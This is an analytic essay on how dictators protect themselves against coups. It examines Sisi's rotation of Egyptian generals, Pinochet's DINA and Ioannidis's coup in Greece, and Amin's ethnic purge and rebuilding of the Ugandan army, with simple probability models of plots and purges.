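The officers who staged the coup with the leader remember when he needed their troops. Their replacements may have been colonels at the time, with no part in the original bargain and no claim on him. His control of promotions also influences officers he has not promoted, since a brigadier who hopes to command a division has reason to avoid generals who are out of favour.

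But promoting an officer doesn't secure his later loyalty. In August 2012 Egypt's elected president, Mohamed Morsi, retired the army's two top officers and made Sisi defence minister and head of the armed forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Egypt's president orders two top military officials to retire* (2012). Less than eleven months later Sisi overthrew him. A leader disciplines generals through his continuing ability to reassign them, which is one reason to rotate them.

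### What rotation prevents and what it costs

A commander who wants to use his troops in a coup has to know which subordinates would follow him. He learns this by working with them, and over time he can put his own men in the posts below him, but frequent transfers interrupt both.

Suppose a commander needs a year in his post to learn whom he can trust, and a coup in the capital needs three commanders with that experience. If postings last T years and start independently, each commander has served at least a year for a fraction 1 − 1/T of the time, and all three have at once for a fraction (1 − 1/T)³.

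| Length of posting | One commander has had his year | All three have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 years | 75% | 42% |
| 20 years | 95% | 86% |

If it also takes a year to learn the job, cutting postings from four years to two reduces the time that each command is in experienced hands by a third, but it reduces the time during which the three could plot together by 70 percent. A leader who fears his officers more than any foreign army may find this worthwhile. But war also requires commanders who know one another, so the loss of effectiveness in a large battle could be much greater than a third.

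Egypt lost the 1967 war after Amer had commanded its armed forces for fourteen years, which suggests that long postings do not guarantee competence. According to the Egyptian Institute for Studies, Nasser and Mubarak left senior commanders in place for long periods to keep the army stable and loyal, while Anwar Sadat, who ruled between them, replaced commanders regularly to stop rival centres of power from forming. Mohamed Hussein Tantawi served as Mubarak's defence minister for twenty years, then led the army in removing him in 2011, when Sisi was director of military intelligence.

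Cross-national data cover promotions better than rotation. The personalism score includes promotions for loyalty, which tend to come early in a leader's rule and to increase after failed coups, but it does not measure how long commanders stay in post. Sudduth's data on purges would often leave out a general who is transferred to a post of equal rank after a year. The argument that rotation protects against coups therefore relies mostly on the histories of particular armies.

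### Sisi and the council that took power with him

The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces (SCAF), which governed Egypt after Mubarak's fall, consists of the country's most senior commanders. It had 26 members in 2021. Sisi already commanded the army when it overthrew Morsi on July 3, 2013, so he began from a much stronger position than a colonel who has to win over his fellow plotters. But he still depended on the other SCAF members, who commanded the field armies, the services and the zones around the main cities.

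Sisi had to leave the army and hand over his command to run for president in 2014. The constitution adopted that year protected his successor as defence minister. Article 234 required SCAF's approval for any appointment to the post, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that this rule was to last for two presidential terms. The article does not mention dismissal, but it could still make one difficult, since a president who removed a minister would need the council's consent to replace him.

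General Sedki Sobhy became defence minister in March 2014. The new chief of staff was Mahmoud Hegazy, the head of military intelligence, whose daughter had married Sisi's son. TIMEP (2014), a policy institute that studies the Middle East, expected the generals to back Sisi strongly, "for a while, at least." That July, according to the Washington Institute's *Egypt's New Military Brass*, two established generals lost their seats on the council when one became an assistant defence minister and the other head of the infantry. They stayed in the army but could no longer vote on who should command it. Their deputies took their places.

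On October 28, 2017, Sisi replaced Hegazy and made him a presidential adviser. Fox News' *Egypt's el-Sissi appoints new armed forces chief of staff* reports that the decree gave no reason. Hegazy's family tie did not prevent his dismissal, which the Egyptian Institute for Studies attributes to disagreements over security. His successor, Mohamed Farid Hegazy, was no relation.

In June 2018 Sisi replaced Sobhy as well, although the constitutional protection was still in force. The new minister, Mohamed Zaki, had led the Republican Guard, which protects the president, and had not been in SCAF at the time of the coup. The council had to approve him, but there is no public record of a debate or vote. By then Sobhy was one of very few members left from 2013. The Egyptian Institute for Studies' *Dismissal Hegazi Dimensions and Interpretations* (2017) counted five, including Sobhy, after Hegazy's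 removal.

*Sisi and the Army* (Gamal 2019) found only two of the 2013 members still on the council by mid-2019. The institute counted three in June 2021, evidently because Osama Askar, who commanded a field army in 2013, had returned as head of operations. If the council also had 26 seats in 2013, the first two counts imply that about a third of the remaining original members left each year. This is rapid, but it does not by itself show a purge, since a strict four-year limit would have removed all of them by July 2017. Brazil's military government limited generals' careers to prevent one-man rule. In Egypt, however, the president approves the lists, so he can make exceptions.

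### Rivals from the officer corps

Sisi dealt more harshly with officers who tried to replace him through an election. Three sought to run in 2018: Ahmed Shafik, a former air force commander; Ahmed Konsowa, a serving colonel; and Sami Anan, whom Morsi had retired as chief of staff in 2012. Hassan (2019) writes in *New Political Struggles for Egypt’s Military* that the authorities put Shafik under house arrest and tried and jailed the other two, along with dozens of officers sympathetic to Anan.

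Anan was arrested on January 23, 2018, three days after he announced his candidacy, according to IHS Markit's *Egyptian military consolidation*. The military judiciary said he was still a reserve officer and accused him of falsely stating in his papers that he had left the forces, of announcing his campaign without the army's permission, and of incitement against the army over his campaign video, according to the Egyptian Institute for Studies' *Egypt Release of Anan & Reshuffle of Top Officers*. He spent almost two years in detention.

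A law passed that summer made this use of reserve status a general presidential power. Law 161 of 2018 lets the president call senior officers back to service for life. The Carnegie Endowment points out that this also bars them from running for office, so they cannot challenge him for the presidency. The law sets no minimum rank, and the *FAQ* by CIHRS, a Cairo human rights group, stresses that the president alone chooses whom it covers. According to the Library of Congress, which described the bill in July 2018, he could also grant the chosen officers judicial immunity for acts committed in the two and a half years after the coup.

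### What each side gained in 2019

In April 2019 parliament approved constitutional amendments that extended the presidential term from four years to six and allowed Sisi to stay in office until 2030. The vote was 531 to 22, with one abstention, according to JURIST's *Egypt parliament passes constitutional amendment extending presidential term* (2019). Voters confirmed the amendments in a referendum on April 20–22.

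The same amendments made permanent the requirement that SCAF approve the defence minister. A revised Article 200 also gave the armed forces the task of preserving the constitution, democracy and the "civil nature" of the state. Hassan argues that this would let the defence minister order an intervention without waiting for the president, even against a president who came from the army. Egyptian generals removed Mubarak and Morsi without such a clause, but it could make an intervention easier to defend and give hesitant officers a reason to join.

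Hassan also notes that deputies shortened the extra time proposed for Sisi before the final vote, and infers that the military and security establishment had disagreed over his term. This is plausible because many deputies had backgrounds in those services. But nothing shows that the generals asked for the change, and Sisi may have given up a few years to make the rest easier to accept.

A 2020 law then required serving and former officers to get SCAF's permission before standing for election, according to The New Arab's *Egypt's general-turned-president, Sisi, ratifies new law barring soldiers from running for office*. This protects Sisi from another challenger like Anan. As written, the law also covers Sisi, a former officer, so a council willing to defy him could use it against him. Another 2020 law raised military pay by 15 percent a year for seven years, according to Egypt Today's *Sisi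 approves amendments to Egyptian military forces' retirement law*.

### Terms of service and reshuffles since 2021

In May 2021 Sisi raised the retirement age for the armed forces to 65. Mohammed, in *Retirement age for Egypt’s military personnel increased to 65*, quotes a member of parliament who said this would help older personnel pass on their expertise. The change also meant that fewer generals had to retire because of their age, which left more of the departures to the president's discretion. Soon afterwards Sisi ratified changes to the laws on officers' service and promotion and on the command of the armed forces.

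Sisi seems to have rotated the generals who directly command troops much faster than the few at the top whom he trusted. In the June 2021 reshuffle, the commanders of the Central Military Zone, which covers Greater Cairo, and the Southern Zone left after one year, and the head of the Signal Corps moved after six months. The Egyptian Institute for Studies is too sweeping when it says that Sisi keeps senior commanders in post for at most two years. Farid Hegazy was chief of staff for four years, and became a presidential adviser when Askar replaced him on October 27, 2021. Zaki was defence minister for six years.

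According to unnamed military sources in The New Arab's *Egypt to remove senior military officers from posts as Sisi tightens grip*, one reshuffle under Zaki replaced about a third of SCAF and put colonels and brigadiers in posts that more senior officers usually held. If this is accurate, Sisi gained commanders who had fewer followers of their own but were also less experienced.

Abdel Meguid Saqr succeeded Zaki as defence minister in July 2024. Middle East Eye reported that Saqr had come back from retirement and was in the same 1977 academy class as Sisi and Zaki. On February 11, 2026, Sisi replaced him with Ashraf Salem Zaher, the director of the Egyptian Military Academy. Zaher graduated in 1989, twelve years after Sisi, according to Ahram Online's *Ashraf Zaher takes oath as Egypt defence minister following Supreme Council approval* (2026). His appointment fits the pattern of replacing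 equals with juniors, though age would have led to much the same result, because Sisi's classmates were by then about 70.

The day before, parliament had approved a cabinet reshuffle that left the defence ministry unchanged, as Al Manassa's *El-Sisi names new defense minister, abolishes public-sector ministry* (2026) reported. Parliament does not vote on the defence minister, so the timing is little evidence of a sudden change of mind. The National's *El Sisi appoints head of military academy as Egyptian defence minister* (2026) called the choice the president's exclusive right. That is legally wrong, because he nominates and the council must approve, but it may describe the practice. Ahram Online adds that the president chairs the council, so his generals consider his nominee in a body he leads.

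The council had been reshuffled again by early March (El-Hamalawy, *Militarization Drive Accelerates, SCAF Quietly Reshuffled*, 2026). On July 9 Sisi promoted the head of operations to lieutenant general and moved him to a crisis-management authority (Alwakeel News, *السيسي يصدر قرارا بتعيين مسؤولين كبار في مصر*, 2026). In September he delegated some of his powers under the conscription and mobilization law to the defence minister (Nawar, *Egyptian President Issues Presidential Decree to Authorize Defence Minister Under Conscription Law*, 2026). Zaher was still in office on October 5, when Sisi chaired a SCAF meeting (Sada El Balad, *الرئيس السيسي يترأس اجتماع المجلس الأعلى للقوات المسلحة*, 2026).

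### Master of the officers or their agent

Observers disagree about how far power has shifted from the army to Sisi. The Egyptian Institute for Studies holds that he has turned rule by the army into rule by one man with a very small circle around him. Sayigh (2025), in *Sisi the Supreme*, also argues that Sisi has blocked the emergence of new centres of power inside the regime. In 2019, Hassan saw a continuing struggle between the president and the army, and Sayigh (2019) thought the armed forces might keep a political role without committing themselves to serve Sisi unquestioningly. In *The Second Republic*, Sayigh (2025) describes "hyperpresidential powers set within a military guardianship", which is compatible with both views.

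The removals show that Sisi can defeat any single general. Hegazy, Sobhy and Anan had each held one of the army's two highest posts, and no part of the army is known to have moved to save them. But a president acting as the officers' agent could also dismiss generals one at a time, provided the rest agreed or did not much mind. The officers' pay rises and immunity are just as ambiguous. Sisi may have needed to grant them to win the council's consent, or he may have been secure already and granted them to keep his soldiers content.

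Records of SCAF's deliberations would be the best evidence of whether Sisi dominates the officers or acts as their agent, especially any case in which SCAF rejected his nominee or he withdrew a name because he expected a rejection. Without these records, researchers could compare each promoted general with others from his academy class. If Sisi is the officers' agent, promotions should mostly follow seniority and the army's own assessments. If he dominates them, men who served under him or in the Republican Guard should overtake better-qualified classmates, and officers close to a dismissed general should stop being promoted. Zaki's career points towards dominance, but one career is not enough to test either explanation.

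Policies that hurt the army would also help show whether the president is its agent. Hassan describes the army as the main gatekeeper of Egypt's economy, with a large network of retired officers who profit from it. If a president took major businesses away from that network and kept his post, it would be hard to call him the army's agent.

The presidential succession may provide the clearest evidence of whether Sisi dominates the officers, because officers who rule collegially can enforce term limits. In 2019 they let Sisi extend his limit to 2030, which favours the view that he does, though they may have preferred him to any alternative. If he extends his rule again over the generals' known objections, that will be much stronger evidence of dominance. If SCAF makes him leave on time and chooses a successor he opposed, the officers will have kept more power than the reshuffles suggest. A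 handover to a general whom both sides like would not settle the question.

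## Secret police turned on fellow officers in Chile and Greece

A leader who picks his own generals still has to learn what they think of him, and they have good reason not to tell him. A security service can find out. Most armies have intelligence branches and military police, but these report through commanders who may sit on the junta. If a service answers to only one member of the junta, he gains an advantage over the others that does not depend on how many troops each has. Idi Amin's State Research Bureau gave him this kind of advantage in Uganda.

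### What the service does to a plot

Whoever controls the secret police can learn from its files which officers have grievances or debts, and who has served with whom. He can then post the most likely plotters to distant garrisons before they have planned anything, so even a small purge lowers the chance of a successful coup.

Early warning helps him against a plot already under way. A plotter has to recruit, and any officer he approaches may report him. In the earlier bargaining example, an officer stages a coup only if his chance of success is above 0.80. Suppose his chance is 0.9 if the plot stays secret, but he must first approach six colleagues, each of whom reports him with probability d. The plot then stays secret with probability (1 − d)^6.

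The effect of a leak depends on who can make arrests. If the chairman has to go through the plotters' superiors, the plotters may hear of it and strike early, with, say, a 0.45 chance of success. That chance falls to 0 if the secret police can arrest an officer without asking his commander.

| Chance that each colleague reports the plot | Plot stays secret | Chance of success if exposed plotters can still strike | Chance of success if the service arrests them first |
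|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 0.874 | 0.847 |
| 2% | 89% | 0.849 | 0.797 |
| 5% | 74% | 0.781 | 0.662 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.689 | 0.478 |

At 2 percent, the officer goes ahead if the chairman has only informers, but waits if the chairman can also arrest people outside the chain of command. At 5 percent, he waits in both cases.

Fear makes officers, even those who dislike the chairman, more likely to report one another. An officer who hears a colleague criticize the chairman cannot tell whether the colleague means it or the service has sent him as a test. Suppose one such conversation in twenty is a test, and an officer who fails to report a test loses 20, as much as a plotter loses in a failed coup. Keeping quiet then carries an expected loss of 1, so he reports his colleague unless betraying him would feel worse than that. The service may need few agents to produce this effect if officers believe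 it has many. Officers who expect to be reported stop talking frankly, and then none of them knows how many others would join a coup.

Reports reach the head of the secret police before they reach the chairman. If the head is planning a coup, he can meet officers, ask what they think of the government and collect their complaints as part of his job. An officer who discovers the plot may end up reporting it to him. The chairman can have a second service watch the first, or appoint a chief whom other officers would never follow, but officers may tell less to a chief they distrust.

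### Pinochet and DINA

Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on September 11, 1973. The junta consisted of General Augusto Pinochet of the army, Admiral José Merino of the navy, General Gustavo Leigh of the air force and General César Mendoza of the Carabineros, the uniformed police. Each service had its own intelligence branch, and the branches competed with one another.

*La DINA* (Amorós, 2009) describes how Pinochet created a new agency, the Dirección de Inteligencia Nacional (DINA), to end these disputes. On November 6 he asked Colonel Manuel Contreras, head of the engineering school at Tejas Verdes, to plan it, and the junta approved the plan six days later. The DINA's first 600 or so members came from all the armed forces and the Carabineros, and carried cards that obliged any authority to cooperate with them.

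Most of DINA's victims were left-wing civilians. Its agents tortured thousands of people and made hundreds disappear. According to a US Senate study cited in the National Security Archive's *The Pinochet Regime Declassified* (2024), DINA eventually had 3,800 officers, agents and administrative staff and an annual budget of $27 million. Contreras claimed about 50,000 informants, a number he had reason to exaggerate.

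Decree Law 521 made DINA official on June 18, 1974, seven months after it began work. The government gazette published only eight of the eleven articles. One article let DINA carry out searches and arrests under the law on illegal weapons, which gave its agents a pretext for detaining people. The secret articles concerned coordination and powers of arrest, according to The Condor Years. The National Security Archive writes that they also empowered DINA to "eliminate" opponents, but the two that Amorós describes grant no such power. One allowed the junta to use DINA for arrests under the state of siege, and the other made DINA the legal successor of the commission set up in November. DINA did not need legal permission to kill, and Chile's truth commission later concluded that it had always exceeded its legal powers.

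Formally, DINA served the whole junta, as Pinochet told army units in a secret memorandum of January 1974. But according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile*, the junta's statute of June 1974 required unanimous decisions and gave executive power to its president. Under these rules, the other three members could not order DINA to do anything without Pinochet's agreement.

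In practice, Contreras took his orders from Pinochet. In a 1997 petition to Chile's Supreme Court, he claimed to have reported to Pinochet every day and to have carried out only missions that Pinochet had ordered. He was asking the court to review his murder conviction, so he had a motive to shift responsibility to Pinochet. But a CIA analysis written while DINA was operating also found that he answered directly to Pinochet, and a former agent, Samuel Fuenzalida, swore in 1987 that all the agents knew it. In April 1975 the American defence attaché reported that the other junta members apparently had no influence over Pinochet's decisions about DINA.

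Contreras also pointed out that he had never received the formal appointment as director that the decree required. The only document that put him in charge, dated November 13, 1973, named him the delegate of the junta's president. This probably made him easier to remove, because his authority came from Pinochet rather than from an office of his own.

### Chilean officers under DINA

The other services kept their intelligence branches after 1973, so DINA never had a monopoly on information. But when DINA clashed with them, especially with Leigh's air force intelligence service, Pinochet backed Contreras, so Leigh could not count on his agents prevailing over Pinochet's.

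Many officers disliked DINA from early on. About eleven weeks after its creation, a senior Chilean military source told an American attaché that there were three sources of power in the country, "Pinochet, God and DINA." Members of the military called the agency "the monster" and expected it to become a Gestapo. These conversations show that officers were afraid but were still willing to talk about it, at least to foreigners.

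They sometimes complained to Pinochet too. At a meeting of army generals in September 1974, he reportedly ended an argument about DINA's conduct by saying "La DINA soy yo" ("I am DINA"), which implied that any general who criticized DINA was criticizing his own commander-in-chief. General Augusto Lutz, who was there, told his daughter about the remark, and she repeated his account to a Spanish judge in 1998. Her testimony is second-hand and came 24 years after the meeting, but it agrees with what others said about the chain of command.

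DINA's clearest act against an officer was the murder of Carlos Prats, Pinochet's predecessor as army commander. Prats had retired and was living in Buenos Aires. On September 30, 1974, a car bomb planted by Michael Townley, DINA's leading assassin abroad, killed Prats and his wife.

It is much less certain that DINA killed two other generals, Lutz and Óscar Bonilla. Lutz died in unclear circumstances two months after the meeting. Bonilla, an early supporter of the coup, died in an air crash in early 1975. Amorós considers the suspicion well founded, but it remains unproven. Any colleagues who shared it at the time had reason to be careful, whether or not it was true.

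Amorós argues that DINA was essential to Pinochet's rise. The timing fits, since he became Supreme Chief of the Nation on June 27, 1974, nine days after the decree appeared, and President of the Republic that December. But there is no direct evidence that Leigh, Merino or Mendoza accepted these changes because they feared DINA. Pinochet also commanded the army, the largest of the services, and might have gained the titles without DINA. The evidence is stronger that DINA gave him control of repression at the other members' expense and made it riskier to criticize him within the army.

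### The Letelier killing and the end of DINA

On September 21, 1976, DINA agents killed Orlando Letelier, who had been Allende's foreign and defence minister, with a car bomb in Washington. The bomb also killed his American colleague Ronni Moffitt. Foreign governments and critics within the Chilean military pressed Pinochet to restrain DINA. In August 1977, as the FBI's investigation closed in on DINA, he replaced it with a new agency, the Central Nacional de Informaciones (CNI).

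The change was mostly cosmetic. Many agents transferred to the CNI, which also reported only to Pinochet. The CNI made fewer people disappear but continued to commit abuses. Pinochet thus gave his officers some of what they wanted but kept his own secret police. Contreras left and later had to retire from the army.

Contreras had gained some independence by then. DINA had set up companies in Chile and abroad and extorted money from detainees, so part of its income did not depend on the budget. It still needed Pinochet's support. In September 1975 Contreras asked him for an extra $600,000, partly for work against the junta's opponents abroad. Contreras also had connections in Washington. In early 1974 Pinochet had asked the CIA to help DINA, and the CIA briefly paid Contreras as a source in 1975.

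American prosecutors charged Contreras and his deputy with the Letelier murder in 1978 and demanded their extradition, but Pinochet refused. According to the National Security Archive, Contreras had made it clear that he had hidden documents showing that Pinochet had ordered the killing. These documents were his best protection, but he could not use them to take over the army.

### Papadopoulos and Ioannidis

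In Greece the head of the military police overthrew the leader he was supposed to protect. A group of colonels seized power on April 21, 1967. Their leader, Georgios Papadopoulos, became prime minister and defence minister. That October Dimitrios Ioannidis, who had helped him in the coup, took command of the military police (ESA).

In December King Constantine tried and failed to overthrow the colonels. Papadopoulos then required officers who wanted to keep government posts to resign from the army. This moved many of his fellow plotters into civilian jobs, but he and his closest aides also gave up their ranks, as The Spectator's *Coup approved* (1973) notes. Ioannidis was one of the few members of the inner circle who stayed in the army.

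Metaixmio's *A dark room*, which draws partly on a secret CIA report, describes how Ioannidis used his position. After the king's failed countercoup, he took charge of watching serving and retired officers, gained a say in transfers to key posts and supported the arrest of senior retired officers for alleged conspiracy. He sent a trusted associate to check even reports that a lieutenant had criticized the regime. People called him the "eyes and ears of Papadopoulos". Under martial law, ESA also became the junta's main force for internal security, according to TIME's *Ioannidis Power in the Wings*, and its interrogators tortured many of the people they arrested.

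Papadopoulos visited military headquarters once a week for a briefing, whereas Ioannidis spent hours there every day with his door open. Young officers came to him to complain about the government, and some thought Papadopoulos had betrayed the aims of the coup. They regarded Ioannidis, who lived simply and had a reputation for honesty, as the coup's guardian. From these conversations he could detect plots against Papadopoulos and also learn who would support one.

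American diplomats reported in an April 1973 telegram, included in the State Department's collection *Greece, Cyprus, Turkey, 1973–1976*, that Ioannidis was gaining influence by exploiting officers' complaints. The embassy still thought a coup would be difficult because Papadopoulos had proven able to find and neutralize dissidents in the army, but much of that ability belonged to Ioannidis.

### The civilian presidency and the coup of November 1973

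In May 1973 the government put down a mutiny in the navy and arrested at least 60 naval officers. On June 1 Papadopoulos abolished the monarchy, made himself provisional president and promised elections before the end of 1974. In October he appointed a civilian politician, Spyros Markezinis, as prime minister. Skeptics thought he wanted to free himself from his military colleagues and take full control, according to TIME's *The Military Ousts Papadopoulos*. That aim would have been compatible with holding elections, because an elected government would have owed less to the officers.

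In July 1973, American intelligence analysts gave him better-than-even odds of surviving the next year or so. They recognized that his senior colleagues could remove him if he made serious mistakes, but called a successful move by discontented hardline officers "very unlikely in the near term at least", because the security services watched those officers closely. The analysts did not allow for the possibility that the officer responsible for much of this surveillance would lead the hardliners himself.

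The plot was under way within about a month. *Greek–American Relations in the Yom Kippur War Concurrence* (Kallivretakis, 2014) collects later statements by Greek generals. General Bonanos said he learned in mid-August that Ioannidis was planning to overthrow Papadopoulos. General Phaedon Gizikis said an emissary told him of a planned coup on September 17. If they were telling the truth, the plot stayed secret for more than two months after senior generals learned of it.

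In mid-November the authorities crushed a student uprising at the Athens Polytechnic, and Papadopoulos imposed martial law. Stylianos Pattakos, another leader of the 1967 coup, later said that the American and British ambassadors had both warned him that Ioannidis was about to act. Pattakos said he passed on the warnings and Papadopoulos dismissed them as "insanities". This account is not proof of what Papadopoulos believed, but the warnings came from foreign diplomats and not from his own security service.

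Tanks entered Athens before dawn on November 25 and seem to have met little or no resistance. Gizikis became president, while Ioannidis ran the junta from behind the scenes. Kallivretakis finds no hard evidence for the belief among some Greeks that the United States removed Papadopoulos for refusing to help it supply Israel during the October war. Papadopoulos had discreetly helped the Americans, and Ioannidis had begun planning the coup before the war started.

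Ioannidis, who had taken control of the army with ESA's help, ruled for eight months. In mid-July 1974 he organized a coup against the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios, which gave Turkey a pretext to invade the island. The invasion brought down the Greek regime on July 24.

### Why one chief obeyed and the other rebelled

Contreras and Ioannidis had similar jobs but different relations with other officers. Chilean officers feared Contreras and complained about him to Pinochet, who could please them by removing Contreras. Greek officers complained about Papadopoulos to Ioannidis. A secret police chief usually needs other commanders' tanks to take power, so he is more dangerous to his leader if officers trust him than if they fear him.

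Two earlier cases fit this explanation. Beria ran a feared security service, and his colleagues ousted him. Tiani commanded Niger's presidential guard, so he had his own troops and depended less on persuading other officers. Neither is a proper test, since Beria's colleagues may have acted against him simply because he was strong.

Another difference is that Pinochet remained commander-in-chief of the army in which Contreras served, while Papadopoulos had left the army. But Sisi also left the army, and he has kept control over promotions and stayed in power. Papadopoulos, however, let Ioannidis influence transfers and kept him at ESA for six years. This suggests that leaving the army endangers a leader mainly when someone else then decides which officers command the important units.

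A leader can counterbalance intelligence services as well as troops. The Ba'athist rulers of Syria and Iraq kept several security services that could watch one another. Pinochet did something similar almost by accident, since he created DINA to end the competition between services but left the others in place. Greece also had more than one security service, but this did not save Papadopoulos. A second service helps a leader only if its reports reach him without passing through the first and he is willing to believe them.

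Cross-national data help only a little in choosing between these explanations. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found long tenures among a few dictators who took control of the security apparatus early, which suggests that such control protects a leader. But in early 1973 an outside observer could reasonably have concluded that Papadopoulos controlled his security services. Coders who know that Ioannidis later overthrew him may decide that he did not, which would make personal control look safer than it was.

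## Purges and ethnic recruitment in Uganda and Ethiopia

Papadopoulos fell because he left much of the choosing and monitoring of officers to a man who turned against him. Idi Amin and Mengistu Haile Mariam relied more on killing. Amin, who seized power in Uganda in 1971, destroyed much of the army he had commanded and recruited a new one, largely from his home region and abroad. Mengistu, a major on Ethiopia's ruling committee, the Derg, came to dominate it by having his rivals on it killed. Amin ruled for eight years, and Mengistu ruled for fourteen after the killings that made him chairman.

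### Shared identity as a sign of loyalty

Ethnic stacking means filling key units and commands with members of the leader's own ethnic or regional group. Because a leader cannot see loyalty directly, he may judge it by an officer's first language and family ties, which are easy to find out. In *When Soldiers Rebel*, Harkness argues that African leaders inherited the colonial practice of building armies on ethnic foundations and treating a shared background as proof of loyalty.

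Ethnicity may at first be a poor guide to an officer's loyalty. Suppose 60 percent of officers from the leader's ethnic group would defend him against a coup, compared with 40 percent of other officers. If he selects by ethnicity, four in ten of the officers from his own group would still not defend him. But once officers from his group hold the best posts, they expect to lose them if he falls, and perhaps to be killed, so the 60 percent may rise to 85. The other officers see that they have no future under him, and their 40 percent may fall to 10. The favouritism then looks justified, although it began with weak evidence. It is also hard to reverse, because the leader would have to readmit men who now have good reason to hate him.

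Stacking an army also creates enemies outside it. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, asks why African rulers exclude whole ethnic groups from power when this can lead to civil war. His answer starts from the fact that no one can force partners who control the security forces to keep their bargain. Each partner therefore builds a personal following in those forces, according to a description of Roessler's later book on the subject by the Oslo research institute PRIO. That following protects him but makes him more dangerous to the others, so the ruler may remove him and his ethnic group from power before he can strike.

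Roessler combined data on ethnic groups' access to power with his own records of who took part in African coups and rebellions. Rulers were more likely to exclude the groups of their fellow conspirators than other groups in the government. In the three years after a purge, these former allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times as likely to rebel as they had been while at the top of the regime.

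A ruler may still gain from the exchange, because a rebellion, unlike a coup, usually starts far from the palace. The figures below are invented, except for the sixteenfold increase.

| In a given year | Ally stays in government | Ally and his group are out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a coup attempt | 10% | 3% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a rebellion begins | 0.5% | 8% |
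| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | 25% | 25% |
| Ruler's risk of losing power | about 5.1% | 3.5% |

The ruler has cut his own risk by about a third, while the country is sixteen times as likely to have a rebellion.

Harkness objects that exclusion may increase both dangers, since officers who expect to be removed will use the troops they still have. If the purge raised the chance of a coup attempt to 20 percent for one year, the ruler's risk that year would be 12 percent. He would need more than four of the quieter years to make up for it, and many dictators do not last that long.

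Undoing ethnic favouritism can provoke officers too. Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, filled the officer corps with his fellow Kikuyu. When his successor, Daniel arap Moi, began to replace them, Kikuyu and Luo junior officers seized Nairobi's airport and the radio station. Loyal units defeated them within hours. Harkness counts this as the only coup attempt in Kenya's history.

The statistical evidence is less settled than the Kenyan case suggests. Harkness (2016), in *The ethnic army and the state*, notes that early cross-national studies found little consistent evidence linking ethnicity to coups. Roessler's sixteenfold difference may also overstate the effect of exclusion, because rulers presumably expel the allies they fear most, and some of those would have fought anyway. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traces the origins of 15 post-Cold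 War civil wars in which rebels represented excluded groups. In nine, the group had mobilized over its exclusion before the war, while in the other six, earlier fighting had led to the exclusion. Since all 15 cases ended in war, they cannot show how often rulers exclude a group without a war following. This is probably quite common, as fewer than one in a hundred ethnic groups goes to war in a given year.

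A review of Roessler's book, *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, describes his finding that rulers more often share power instead of excluding challengers when both sides are strong. Sharing power then lowers the risk of rebellion but raises the risk of a coup.

### Amin destroys an army

Before 1971 the Ugandan army had two strong northern factions. One consisted of Acholi and Langi soldiers, and President Milton Obote was a Langi. The other came from West Nile, a district in the far north-west. Idi Amin, the army commander, belonged to one of West Nile's smaller ethnic groups, the Kakwa, and recruited heavily in the district. In late 1970 Obote demoted Amin and his closest associates, but they kept control of their units. They overthrew Obote on January 25, 1971, while he was at a summit in Singapore.

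Amin claimed that Obote had been about to use Acholi and Langi troops to disarm everyone else. In Harkness's account of this claim, those two groups made up roughly 75 percent of the army. That figure is hard to reconcile with *Exclusionary elite bargains and civil war onset*, which reports that all northerners together, including men from West Nile, made up 61 percent of soldiers in 1969. Amin had an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat, though his demotion suggests he did not invent it.

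A week after the coup, Amin set up a Defence Council, which soon replaced the cabinet as the main decision-making body. It resembled a junta, but Amin chaired it as commander-in-chief, and its other members were the chiefs of the army and air staffs and anyone else he chose to appoint in writing. Officers whose seats depended on him could not easily use the council to restrain him.

The killing began at once, and in the first weeks Amin's men mostly targeted officers who might resist, including the chief of staff, Suleiman Hussein. But a disproportionate number of the victims were Acholi and Langi, and hundreds of soldiers from these groups fled abroad to join Obote. In April Sudan sent back several hundred deserters, and Amin's forces massacred them. The regime now feared an army of exiles, which the purge had helped to create, and Amin used this threat to justify the indiscriminate killing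 of Acholi and Langi soldiers that followed.

Several thousand soldiers probably died, but any more exact figure is a guess. One estimate is that about 5,000 Acholi and Langi soldiers were dead or missing within months. Another is that 5,000 to 6,000 died in barracks massacres between May and July 1971, but the separate estimates for the four barracks usually named add up to only about 1,100 to 1,200. The journalist Patrick Keatley thought that up to two-thirds of the original army died within a year, which would be some 6,500 men if the army was still about as large as in 1968, when it had 9,800. These estimates cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together.

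Some of the killing did not follow the plan. Amin's men also murdered soldiers from the Teso, an eastern group, many of whom had not resisted the coup. Witnesses told the researcher Thomas Lowman that these murders resulted from confusion. Soldiers carrying out an ethnic purge make mistakes because they have to judge men quickly by their names or speech.

### The new army

Amin recruited 19,742 soldiers in 1971, which brought the army to 27,000 on paper. At the end of the year the authorities could account for only 11,409. The recruits came from West Nile, southern Sudan and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and included former rebels from Sudan and Zaire.

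Amin could not have staffed an army with Kakwa alone, because the 1959 census counted only about 50,000 of them, including women and children, or 0.8 percent of the population. Foreigners also appealed to him because they had no following in Uganda and owed their position entirely to him. The Nubians were useful too. They are a small Muslim community descended from soldiers the British had brought into their forces from Sudan, and Amin was also Muslim.

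Amin then reduced the number of West Nile groups that shared power. In July 1971 he removed Valentine Ochima, the highest-ranking Alur officer, from the Defence Council and imprisoned him. After a failed invasion by exiles loyal to Obote in 1972, Amin's men shot Ochima, and Amin dismissed the other Alur officers from important posts. He turned next on the Madi and then on the Lugbara, the largest group in West Nile, each of whom could see what had happened to the group before them. By the end of 1973, all three groups, which had helped bring Amin to power, had lost most of their influence.

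*Exclusionary elite bargains and civil war onset* gives the backgrounds of 22 key army officers in 1977:

| Background | Share of population in 1959 | Officers among the top 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Kakwa | 0.8% | 7 |
| Sudanese | 0.4% | 4 |
| Nubian | 0.1% | 2 |
| Other West Nile groups | 7.2% | 6 |
| All other Ugandans | 91.5% | 3 |

Seventeen of the 22 were Muslims, in a mostly Christian country.

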